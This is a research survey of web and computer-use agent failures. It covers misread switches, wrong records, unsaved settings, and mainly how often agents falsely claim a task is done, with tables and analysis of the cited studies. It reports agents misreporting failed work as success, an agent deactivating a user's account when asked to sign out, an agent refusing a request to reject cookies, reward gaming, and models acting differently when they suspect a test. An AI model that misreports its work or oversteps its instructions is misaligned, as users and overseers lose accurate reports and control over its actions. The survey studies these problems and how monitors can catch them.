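Misreading values was a main reason that even the best models lost points in the office tests. An agent can also read every word correctly and still misunderstand a control. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* notes that missing labels can stop an agent from completing a task. *Build agent-friendly websites*, from web.dev, adds that an agent working from a screenshot may find a button but not know what it does.

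Switches are harder because the agent has to know their current position. If the instruction is to turn off marketing emails and they are already off, the agent should leave the switch alone. Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks from both starting positions, without directions:

| Model | Solved when settings started on | Solved when settings started off | Solved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51 | 53 | 47 |
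| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 29 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 25 | 10 |

Most of these tasks ask the agent to turn something off, sometimes along with turning something else on. A model that clicks every switch the instruction mentions will therefore do better when the settings start on, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both do. Gemini 3 Pro shows no such bias, but it still made the mistake occasionally. When asked to turn off three kinds of message on the sports site Goal, it turned all three on.

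Wording can also mislead agents. One site had a switch for opting out of the sale of personal data, and it was already on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both clicked it, which opted the user back in.

Ramesh and colleagues go further and name switches as a primary cause of failure, but the evidence for this is weaker than the comparison of starting positions. They had an LLM identify the control that caused each failure. For Gemini 3 Pro, it picked the switch in 18 of the 98 cases that involved one, but a button in only 3 of 111. Some of these counts can't be right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the successes and switch failures add up to 101, but there were only 98 cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the LLM picked no control, although the model made outright errors in 25 cases. Gemini 3 Pro's success rates were also nearly the same for cases with a switch (82%) and cases with a button (83%).

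These errors are usually silent. The researchers reviewed up to 40 failed runs per model by hand and found 94 in which the agent misunderstood the state of a control. In 76 runs, it also mistook the wrong result for a success.

### Choosing the record and the control

Many forms begin with a choice between records that look alike. Chung and colleagues planted products that look the same as the right one in the list of results and differ only in a detail on their own page, such as the seller. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 98.7% of tasks with one look-alike and 89.8% with three, while Fara fell from 64.1% to 32.8%. When a failed run diverged from a successful one, the most common wrong step for every agent was opening an item's page, often that of the wrong item.

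An agent can also misidentify a control. Fara had to filter a list of software projects by the programming language TypeScript. It clicked the word "TypeScript" in one project's entry instead of the filter option, then sorted the unfiltered list, starred the top project and reported success. In other runs, it found the right page but clicked next to the star or upvote button.

The most harmful wrong choice in the settings study came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to sign out of Pinterest. It couldn't find the sign-out option, so it deactivated the account, reasoning that this would also sign the user out.

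Some buttons look functional but do nothing. The test site in *Whose Agent Are You?*, part of a system called MARK, has two pages with the same layout and the same Submit button, but the button works on only one of them. The paper does not report how each agent treated the button that doesn't work. The prompt also told the agents to move on after one interaction, so a single click on that button would not show that an agent had been fooled.

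Another MARK page has a button that appears only when the cursor is over a panel. The agents built on AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it, but Skyvern's agent and the agents running GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. Nobody had told them the button was there, but people filling in forms often aren't told either. So even recent models may miss a control that they have to uncover.

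A harness that numbers the controls can also fail when the site rebuilds part of the page after the agent has read it, because number 15 may then belong to a different control or to none. Ramesh and colleagues had the same problem with their own tools. On sites that keep regenerating their page structure, such as Grammarly, a standard recorder often couldn't find the controls it had recorded. The MARK researchers suggest, but did not test, that outdated numbers are one reason the Browser Use agent's typing varied so much between runs, since it may have had to fill in some fields again.

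### Entering the value

*ComponentBench* gives the most detailed measurements of this stage. Each of its 2,910 tasks centres on one of 97 kinds of control, and a program checks the value after the agent has committed it. If the page has an Apply button, an agent that chooses the right option but doesn't press Apply fails the task. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices for late payments in euros, on a page with two similar tables that have the same kind of controls.

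People needed a median of two steps per task. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, but only 48.9% when it had just a screenshot and had to give coordinates. The larger GPT-5.4 depended less on the tree, scoring 81.5% with it and 83.8% without. Agents still averaged below 60% on sliders, draggable lists and the bars that resize neighbouring panels, although people finish such tasks in one or two steps. A banner appears as soon as the committed value is right, so these scores do not measure whether an agent can tell by itself that it has finished.

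Some controls are hard for the harness to reach. If a form sits in an embedded frame (a page inside the page), the automation software may have to switch to that frame before it can type. A canvas, such as Excel's grid, may offer no separate field to type into. Ramesh and colleagues had to extend the WebVoyager harness to detect controls inside pop-ups.

More dangerously, that harness also pressed Enter after everything the agent typed. On some forms, this submits the data before the agent has filled in the rest, so the researchers removed the keypress.

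Other errors put strange text in a field. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to delete the description in a user's OpenStreetMap profile. It first sent an empty entry, which the harness defines as clearing the box, and then typed "CLEAR_ALL". Fara once joined two product names in a shop's search box, probably because the old text was still there.

A user who looks at the form can easily spot these mistakes. A wrong but believable value, such as the invented phone number on ClawBench's charity form, is much harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Flash made an error between these two in how easy it was to spot when it asked Grammarly for a report on the user's personal data. The message was right, but its title asked the company to delete the data.

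### Forgotten conditions and unwanted defaults

UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty and put it in the basket. It opened a likely product and added it without scrolling down to the warranty details. In its reasoning, it stated that the dress had a two-year warranty, although it had never seen that on the page. The same model did check the condition in another task, where it opened all three camping products in the results, compared their weights and chose the right one.

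In WebStep, the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had seen more than 96% of the relevant information on average before they acted, compared with 76% to 80% for the three small models. When the stronger models did act too early, they had usually failed to open an item or look at another page.

Agents also miss some of a task's conditions when a form has several parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to leave only one kind of email from Wolfram switched on, but it dealt with the first tab and never opened another that held more email settings. On Moodle's long notification page, the column headings scroll out of view, and agents lost track of which column was which.

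Sometimes the site has already selected something the user wouldn't want. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrickyArena, a set of four test websites with 14 manipulative designs that the researchers can turn on or off. On the shopping site, one design adds a warranty to the basket along with the product. An agent that goes straight to the checkout buys the warranty too, even though it may have completed every step of the task correctly.

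When a page had one such design, the six agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. This average covers all the designs, including pop-ups, not just unwanted defaults. The agents that were best at the tasks were also the most vulnerable, possibly because weaker agents often fail before they reach the checkout, where they would pay for the warranty. Step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick worked better than general warnings, but they reduced the rate by only about 32% on average. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the 41% is weak evidence about current agents.

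Consumer products can also make choices the user didn't ask for. Ramesh and colleagues found that Google's agent in Chrome accepted cookies on Puma's website during another task. When they asked it directly to reject cookies there, it refused. They saw the same behaviour in Perplexity's Comet browser.

### Saving and submitting

A settings page often shows the new value as soon as the agent clicks, but the website doesn't store it until the agent presses Save. Gemini 3 Pro turned off two kinds of email notification on the games shop Steam, but didn't scroll down to "Save Changes" before reporting that it had finished. GPT-5 mini did the same with a video setting on Reddit. Kimi's sales order in WebArena-Pro was also left unsaved, though Kimi had run out of actions.

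When an agent misses a validation message, the page can look just as convincing, because the values may stay on the screen after the browser or the server rejects them. Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues count these cases separately, so it is unclear how common they are.

An agent also needs to wait for the site's reply. One MARK page delays its confirmation by 1.5 to 3 seconds, but the results don't show whether agents wait for it. The researchers report that four of the six agents, including the three with recent models, skipped this page in all 30 trials. Yet the paper appears to count 210 page requests for each of those four, or seven per trial, so these agents probably did open the page. The record of their clicks there may have been lost, because MARK's script normally sends it when a page closes or goes out of view, and this was the last page of the run.

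Some agents stop before the final click by design. Fara's developers trained it to stop when the next step would require personal or payment details. In one WebStep task, it had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool. It chose the right condo, reached the "Confirm and pay" page and stopped. An ordinary check would count that run as a failure. Chung and colleagues count it as a success under a rule called Safe Pass, which they present as a way to tell a safeguard from a lack of ability.

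The paper's rule is broader than that. A run passes if the agent reaches the right item and has enough information to act, even if it never takes the final action. An agent that can't operate the button therefore gets the same credit as one that stops to protect the user's money. Taken literally, the rule would also pass the runs in which Fara's click missed the star button, although the paper presents those as failures.

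All the success rates in the paper use Safe Pass, which may have raised those of the small models considerably. UI-TARS has a success rate of 37.1%, but only 27.7% of its runs ended with the required final action. Part of that gap may come from runs that continued after the task was complete, as when UI-TARS starred an email and then opened the folder of starred messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 88.3% of its runs with the final action, which is more than its success rate. The researchers could make Safe Pass more informative by reporting safeguard stops separately, because a user can approve a payment but can't easily help an agent that keeps missing the button.

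Other agents carry on for too long. GPT-5 mini set Docker's cookie preferences correctly, then kept opening and closing the cookie notice until it ran out of actions. On the settings tasks without directions, it ran out of time or actions in 81 of 200 cases, compared with 9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Which errors remain in stronger models

Stronger models have largely stopped making mechanical errors, such as misplaced clicks, at least in the office software that Artificial Analysis tested. Gemini 3 Pro also seems much less likely than the weaker models to get stuck in a loop or to click every switch the instruction mentions.

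Agents still misread pages and fail to check their results. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly concluded that it had succeeded in 17 of the 35 runs that the judges marked as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had trouble with similar-looking records. But neither the settings study nor WebStep includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unknown how often the newest models make these mistakes.

Many of the remaining errors on settings pages are lapses that the same model avoids on another attempt. Ramesh and colleagues ran some tasks three times, choosing all the first-round failures and up to two successes from each website. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this part of the study, solved 90% of its 98 tasks at least once but only 51% all three times. On about 39% of these tasks, then, the model could change the setting but sometimes failed to. The selection favours difficult tasks, so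 the 90% and 51% figures would probably be higher for the full set.

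## How often do agents say a task is done when it is not?

Many mistakes in forms leave a page that looks normal, so the user often has only the agent's closing message to go by. Across different tests, agents reported from 3% to about 95% of their failed tasks as done, depending on the model, the task and how visible the failure was. The best evidence for late-2026 models working in a browser is still the office test by Artificial Analysis, where agents reported the work as done in 349 of 400 flawed attempts. Most other studies used older or smaller models, and several tested agents that call software interfaces directly instead of using web pages.

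### What happened and what the agent reported

A run can end in six ways, depending on whether the agent did the task and what it reported:

| | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | True success | False success |
| Agent reports failure | Mistaken report of failure | Honest failure |
| Agent reports nothing | Finished without stopping | Unfinished run |

In an honest failure, the agent tells the user that it failed. If an agent runs out of steps or time before it reports anything, the user usually notices that the run is unfinished. Some runs are hard to classify. For example, Zhang and colleagues call one DoorDash run a false completion, although Sonnet had said only that the items in the basket were correct.

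Ordinary success rates don't show whether an agent reports its results correctly. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated household robots, which had to do things like switch on a lamp and then report the result. Each run received two scores, one for whether the house ended up in the right state and one for whether the agent also reported this correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the right state in about 40% of 1,000 runs. When a correct report was also required, Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL 17.4%, largely because InternVL often kept going until its steps ran out. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to false reports.

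Agents on ordinary computers also misjudge when a task is finished. In one Excel run that Kodandaram and colleagues recorded, the agent created the new sheet the user wanted, then kept pressing the same control and made several more. GPT-5 stopped too early, continued without effect or repeated an action in 17.6% of the commands it only partly carried out.

Studies also calculate the rate of false successes from different totals. An agent that reports half of its failures as successes could mislead its user once in 200 tasks or once in three, depending on how often it fails. To judge whether a message such as "your appointment is booked" is reliable, a user needs to know what share of such messages are false.

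### Customer-service agents

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the largest study of false success. It covers 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer and uses software tools to change bookings, orders or phone settings. A program then compares the final state with the correct one. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and did not use a browser.

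| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed conversations. Most conversations succeeded, so if every successful one ended with a claim of success, about 11% of all claims of success were false in the airline domain, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom.

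The differences between models were even larger. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. All these models are now several releases old.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for certain phrases. "Successfully" or "has been processed" indicated a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human indicated an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. In a manual check of 200 messages, human labels matched 91.5% of these classifications.

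The phrase search can label a run a false success even when the agent's statement is true, and the manual check may not correct this. For example, an agent can truthfully write that it has refunded $245 and still fail the task because it did not change the delivery address. A customer who took this to mean everything was settled would be wrong, but the agent would have left something out rather than made up a refund.

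The second part of the study avoids the wording problem. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as Venmo and Spotify, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. Advani found that the agent had recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 runs that failed AppWorld's own tests.

The 75.8% figure comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are very old models. Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, so the figure is not a share of all failures. The study also excluded two of the four agent designs because they record "success" whenever they finish, which turns every failure they finish into a false success. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026), a paper about agents that operate screens, makes the same point about any agent whose harness accepts each finished run as complete.

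Advani leaves open whether the results extend to web navigation. Browser agents may do worse because they often can't see what the server stored, whereas a software interface usually returns an explicit result. But a web page can also display an error.

### Can software catch the false claims?

Advani also tested whether an LLM judge could pick out the false successes. The measure was AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose the judge gives every run a suspicion score $S$. If we draw one false success and one true success at random, then

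$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{false}} > S_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{false}} = S_{\text{true}}).$$

This score is the chance that the judge rates the false success as more suspicious than the real one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Five judge models read tau2-bench conversations under several sets of instructions. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. GPT-4o scored 0.49 on the full conversation, no better than guessing. Sonnet reached only 0.63 even when Advani gave the judges the official requirements for the task.

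Advani argues that confident closing messages mislead the judges, which did give lower suspicion scores to runs with confident wording than to runs that admitted failure. But this can't be the main reason for the judges' poor performance, because removing the closing message helped Sonnet only a little and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Removing everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tools' output, didn't help much either. The judges apparently had trouble determining from the tools' output whether the agent had made the right change.

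A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns which are typical of false successes. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The program takes about a millisecond per conversation, while a judge takes about four seconds.

Advani also simulated a monitoring team that can review only the most suspicious 10% of conversations. The team would find 72% of the false successes with the word-counting classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the conversations it reviewed using the classifier would be false alarms. The 72% is hard to reconcile with the classifier's AUROC of 0.83, so it probably comes from an easier test in which the classifier had trained on other conversations about the same tasks.

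The published comparison of false alarms also makes the judge look better than it is. Its reported precision is 58%, against the classifier's 50%, but the figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test set consisted of false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. With the classifier's mix of conversations, the judge's precision would be closer to 10%. The classifier therefore has a real advantage, though its exact size is uncertain.

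On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but the task was different. The judges were tested only on failed runs. In half of these the agent falsely claimed success, and in the other half it admitted failure. The classifier appears to have made the same distinction. A monitor could read that from the agent's status entry, so the 0.95 is poor evidence that a classifier can tell a false success from a true one.

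The classifier also relies on vocabulary specific to the domain it was trained on. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70. A classifier for a clinic's booking site would need labelled examples from that site. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in about 20% to 25% of cases.

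Advani's study used older judges, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, which may explain why its results look inconsistent with the newer judges that agree with programs or people on more than 90% of runs. A judge can also be right about most runs and still miss many false successes.

### A small experiment in a browser

In 2026, an independent developer directly measured how often agents falsely reported success in a browser. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each of four short tasks 20 times, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. The table gives the number of false successes.

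| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Agents reported success in 155 of the 160 runs. They had completed the task in 64 of these and had not in the other 91, so about 59% of the reports of success were false. The remaining five runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, ran out of steps. No agent reported that it had failed.

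But 77 of the 91 false successes come from the two middle tasks, which the models failed in 77 of 80 runs. These tasks are short and simple, so the instructions may be unclear or the checks may be wrong. Dong and colleagues found both kinds of fault in established benchmarks. Without those two tasks, the experiment has 14 false successes in 80 runs, all from the deletion task. The agents still never admitted a failure, but 14 cases are much weaker evidence than 91 that they never do.

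The developer studied the login task more closely with a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. A successful login replaced the page's "Login" link with a "Logout" link. In one run, the agent logged in and correctly noted that the Logout link showed it had succeeded. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. In its closing message, it cited the reappeared Login link as evidence of success.

Llama falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs (38%), though the rate ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions with the same settings. In the failed runs, it took one extra step by clicking Logout. Mistral Small treated the same link as a sign that the task was finished and stopped.

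Logout was the first item in the numbered list of controls that the agent received. After the developer inserted three decoy links above it, the failures fell from 34 in 89 runs to none in 26. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the true failure rate had been only 10%, the lowest in any session, the probability of no failures in 26 independent runs would have been about 6%.

The decoys raised the success rate but did not make the agent better at recognising that it had finished. Llama seems to have favoured the first item in the list, and the decoys put a harmless item there. If a site redesign moved Logout back to the top, the failures could return. Position can't fully explain the failures, though, because Mistral Small had Logout in the same place and never clicked it.

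In another test, the developer deleted the browser's cookies halfway through the login and reloaded the page, which ended the session. Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported failure in 18 of 20 runs. It had reported none of its 50 failures on the other tasks. So the model can report a failure, at least when the page makes it obvious.

All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. One person designed, ran and checked the experiment, and found several faults in the harness. In one abandoned round, the harness had been revealing the page changes to the agent. Nobody can repeat the Llama runs on the same service because the provider has withdrawn the model. The experiment is useful mainly as a record of what happened in its runs, and its failure rates shouldn't be applied to Opus 5.5 or Astra.

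### Progress reports before the end

An agent could also report its progress during a task, which would warn the user or harness earlier. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, using the telecom part of tau2-bench. They told agents to end every message with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag for a message, they replayed the conversation up to that message and inspected the resulting state.

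Of the 11 models that ran the full set, four usually left out the tag naming the task's current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it, and their tags were right at more than 90% of the points before they acted, about 88% of those after the task was complete, and only 6% to 12% of those in between. Most of the wrong tags named a stage that was already over. For example, GPT-5.5's tag might indicate that it was ready to act when it had already changed something. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete too early.

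The newest models in the study made the opposite mistake, tagging finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra gave the right stage at all 726 points in the middle of a task, but at only 48.1% of the 135 points after completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. Whenever these three models were wrong after completion, they named an earlier stage.

This is better than claiming success too early, but a harness that waits for "completed" might keep the agent working on a finished booking, and the extra steps could do harm, as Llama's click on Logout did. Some of the wrong tags may also be reasonable, because the agents were less likely to report completion when the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved or when the task ended with a transfer to a human.

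Astra's score also depended on how the researchers parsed its replies. Astra wrapped them in a data format that the strict parser rejected, so under that parser none of its tags counted as correct. A harness that parsed replies the same way would have received no usable progress reports from Astra.

### What developers report

Recent system cards, which are developers' safety reports on new models, suggest that false claims are becoming rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, though the card's summary gives no rate. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows an operator's instructions to say something false when it considers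 the harm small. An agent that a shop has told to reassure customers might therefore give less accurate reports.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about the June system card, cites rates of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, a very large improvement within a few months. The improvement may not carry over fully to browsers, where an agent can't run a test suite to check whether a clinic has received its booking.

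Tests of honesty are also harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2. According to the card, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the card doesn't show whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model could be more careful with its claims in an audit than when shopping for a user.

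### What a report of success is worth

The share of "done" messages that are false depends on how often the agent succeeds and what share of its failures it reports as done. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, succeeds at 80% of them, and reports 87% of its failures as done. The 80% is invented for illustration, and the 87% comes from the office test, where agents reported 349 of 400 flawed attempts as done.

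- The agent completes 800 tasks and reports all of them as done.
- It fails 200 tasks and reports 87% of them, or 174, as done.
- The user receives 974 reports of success, of which 174 are false, or about 18%.

With $s$ for the success rate and $f$ for the share of failures reported as done, the general formula is

$$P(\text{not done} \mid \text{reported done}) = \frac{(1-s)f}{s+(1-s)f}.$$

The table applies it to other success rates and to values of $f$ close to those Advani found in the telecom and airline domains.

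| Success rate | 3% of failures reported as done | 45% | 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 31% | 47% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 10% | 18% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

An agent that succeeds 98% of the time makes few false reports of success, even if it almost never admits a failure. But the user then has little reason to check, and the false reports are harder to find. In the 80% example, someone who investigates only the 26 admitted failures will miss the other 174.

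The formula assumes that the agent reports every real success. If it reported only half of the 800 successes but still made 174 false claims, about 30% of its "done" messages would be false. A model like Astra that reports completion less readily might also make fewer false claims, so the 30% figure is not a prediction for Astra.

### Why agents make false claims

The most common explanation is that agents accept weak evidence that they have finished. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use screens with agents that use typed commands, describes runs in which the screen-based agents declared success without checking the exported file or the saved setting. Coding agents make similar mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved, and 56 of these treated a completed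 step or a limited check as proof of the whole result. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading the code to a different branch from the one the user's request tracked.

These studies describe failures after the fact, so they don't prove that a final check would have prevented them. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a desktop agent that has parts designed to prevent early stopping and repeated actions. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 77.5% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, but false completion was still its most common kind of failure.

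*StressWeb* (2026) tested more directly whether agents make false claims because they don't notice that something has gone wrong. It compared the number of web tasks that agents completed with the number they claimed to have completed. Agents claimed too many even on normal sites, and the gap grew when *StressWeb* changed how the sites behaved. Two of these changes sharply reduced real successes, while claims stayed fairly high. Together with the deleted-cookies case, this suggests that agents report obvious failures but often miss subtle ones. Interfaces that silently accept bad values probably add to the problem.

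Chen and colleagues repeated their household test with added feedback on the results of the agent's actions. Most models completed more tasks, but final reports improved only in models whose reports already tended to match the state of the house.

Agents may also make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the result. In tau2-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer can check the state of the service, and false success made up only 3% of failures. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain had such a customer and it differed from the other two in other ways. To test it, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

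Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate in Advani's customer-service data, often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking whether it had. But this is a single model that differs from the others in many ways. Wang, Wang and Wu made a fairer comparison by running models in different reasoning modes. Switching modes changed the kinds of mistakes in the models' progress reports but did not eliminate them.

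One of the largest increases in false completion came when the same study removed a tool the agent needed and told the agent that another system would handle the unfinished step. Across nine models, the rate of false "completed" reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of the agents may have meant that their own part was complete. The main comparison made both changes at once, so the rise can't be attributed to the missing tool alone. The risk for users is that an agent may report success in booking an appointment because it expects a receptionist to confirm it later.

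Some agents may also lack a clear instruction to report failure. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) adds one to the prompts of several screen-operating agents, telling them to end with a failure status if the request contradicts itself or the element they need doesn't match. Qwen3-VL can do this by ending a run with the status "failure", while OS-Atlas uses an action called "IMPOSSIBLE". Agents need such an option to report failure honestly, but having it isn't enough. The AppWorld agents that could record "fail" still recorded "success" in about three quarters of the failures they reported on.

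Training could also contribute if it rewards an agent for work that only looks complete. None of these studies tests this by training otherwise identical models with different rewards. Anthropic did find that some of its computer-use training had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details, and that related ways of gaming the reward then appeared in environments outside the training set. This suggests that a faulty reward can teach behavior that spreads to other environments, but guessing login details is different from reporting a booking that was never made.

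## Do successful agents read the page or follow a routine they already know?

Most successful runs probably involve both reading the page and following a familiar routine, and a success rate doesn't show how much of each. Researchers can learn more by changing the page and repeating the task. In 2025, some small open models almost always clicked the same spot even after researchers had erased the button there. Among much stronger models, released up to April 2026, success rates fell by about 23 percentage points when websites behaved unexpectedly, compared with about 10 for people. None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

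### Where routines come from

Scripted behaviour can come from people, from an agent's own earlier runs or from training.

People write routines into prompts and harnesses. *Darwinian Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents that operate screens, includes a prompt with rules against repeating a failed step or writing code for controls the agent can't yet see. These rules push the agent towards reading the screen. But under another rule, the agent must stop once it has coded the requested action, without adding any "confirmation" steps, so it may press "Save" and leave without checking the result.

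A routine can also be ordinary code. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) describes a hand-written program that searched a test shop for almonds and rice crackers and collected their prices. The shop came in six designs, and three broke the program. It needed new code to read titles and prices in the third design, to handle an icon button in the fourth and to submit the search with the Enter key in the fifth. If an agent relies on code like this, its failure on a redesigned page may be weak evidence about its model's ability.

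Some agents save a procedure or a screenshot from one run and retrieve it for a similar task. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from LibreOffice Impress, where an agent had to apply the "Dissolve" transition to a slide. Without memory, it wrongly guessed that the setting was in the Slide menu. A saved screenshot suggested going through a sidebar, which was correct, but the agent still had to find a small icon in the current window.

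Models can pick up habits in training that nobody wrote down. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agent-ScanKit* that a model may have learned to expect a confirm button at the bottom right. Such a habit is harder to fix than a bad prompt or saved procedure, because there is no text for a developer to edit or delete.

### Why a successful trace cannot settle it

Suppose a trace shows an agent completing Ana's booking without a mistake. An agent that read every label would do this. So would an agent repeating last week's booking, or one with a habit of pressing the bottom button. How much the trace helps to decide between them depends on how likely each kind of agent was to produce it:

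$$\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{trace})}{P(\text{routine}\mid\text{trace})}=\frac{P(\text{trace}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{trace}\mid\text{routine})}\times\frac{P(\text{reading})}{P(\text{routine})}$$

On a standard form, an agent that reads the page and one that follows a routine take the same steps, so the trace barely changes the odds that the agent read the page. If the form has "Cancel" at the bottom right, where a submit button often goes, and the agent avoids it, the trace is better evidence of reading. When the task is only to find information, the agent may have recalled the answer from training without using the page.

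Anyone with access to an agent's prompt, code and saved procedures can see which routines were available to it. These materials don't show whether the agent used those routines or what habits it learned in training.

The agent's written reasoning doesn't show whether it read the page, either. A model can write "I see the Book appointment button at the bottom" because the button is there or because such buttons usually are. The small model UI-TARS, for example, wrote that a dress had a two-year warranty without seeing one on the page. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) found that agents' reasoning and actions often didn't match, with or without extra training, and called this the most striking failure they observed.

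### What a changed page can reveal

The table shows how four kinds of agent would behave in two perturbation tests of the dental booking.

| Agent | The button moves | The 14th is no longer free |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the page | Books the appointment | Asks about another day |
| Clicks a remembered position | Misses the button | Clicks where the 14th used to be |
| Looks for a remembered label | Books the appointment | Keeps trying to book the 14th |
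| Is confused by any change | Fails | Stops or does something random |

Evidence that an agent reads the page must include both consistent success after irrelevant changes and the correct new action after relevant ones. Neither is enough alone, because an agent that looks for a remembered label can handle a moved button, and a confused agent also changes its behaviour when the 14th disappears.

The tester also has to allow for chance. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will, on average, fail 20% of the tasks it has already solved when it tries them again, even if nothing on the page changes. Repeated runs on the original page show how much of a drop is due to chance.

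A drop can also occur because the changed page is harder. Reversing something without making the page harder to read can rule this out. For example, half the runs could use a form with "Confirm" on the right and "Cancel" on the left, and the other half could use the opposite arrangement. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on one form and 60% on the other has a position habit, while one that succeeds 78% of the time on both has some other problem.

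Ramesh and colleagues' switch test used this kind of reversal. An agent that always clicked the switch could not have solved a task from both starting positions, so Gemini 3 Pro's success on most of the tasks is fairly good evidence that it read the switches. The decoy links that stopped Llama from clicking "Logout" similarly revealed a habit.

### Clicking where the button used to be

Cheng and colleagues tested small open models on screenshots from phones. They started from steps that a model had already got right, where it had clicked the correct button or icon. They then altered the screenshot in one of three ways:

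- They covered the target with a black block of 50 pixels.
- They erased the target and filled the gap to match the pixels around it.
- They cut out the quarter of the screen that contained the target and enlarged it to full size.

Their main measure of memory is the share of clicks that stay within 50 pixels of the original click. For $N$ screenshots, with $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the original click and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ for the click on the altered image, it is

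$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl(\lVert \mathbf{p}'_i-\mathbf{p}_i\rVert \le 50\bigr).$$

The table gives this share for five of the eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how many points each model's success rate fell on the enlarged images.

| Model | Target covered | Target erased | Quarter enlarged | Success lost when enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.2 |
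| Aguvis-7B | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.7% | 47.0 |
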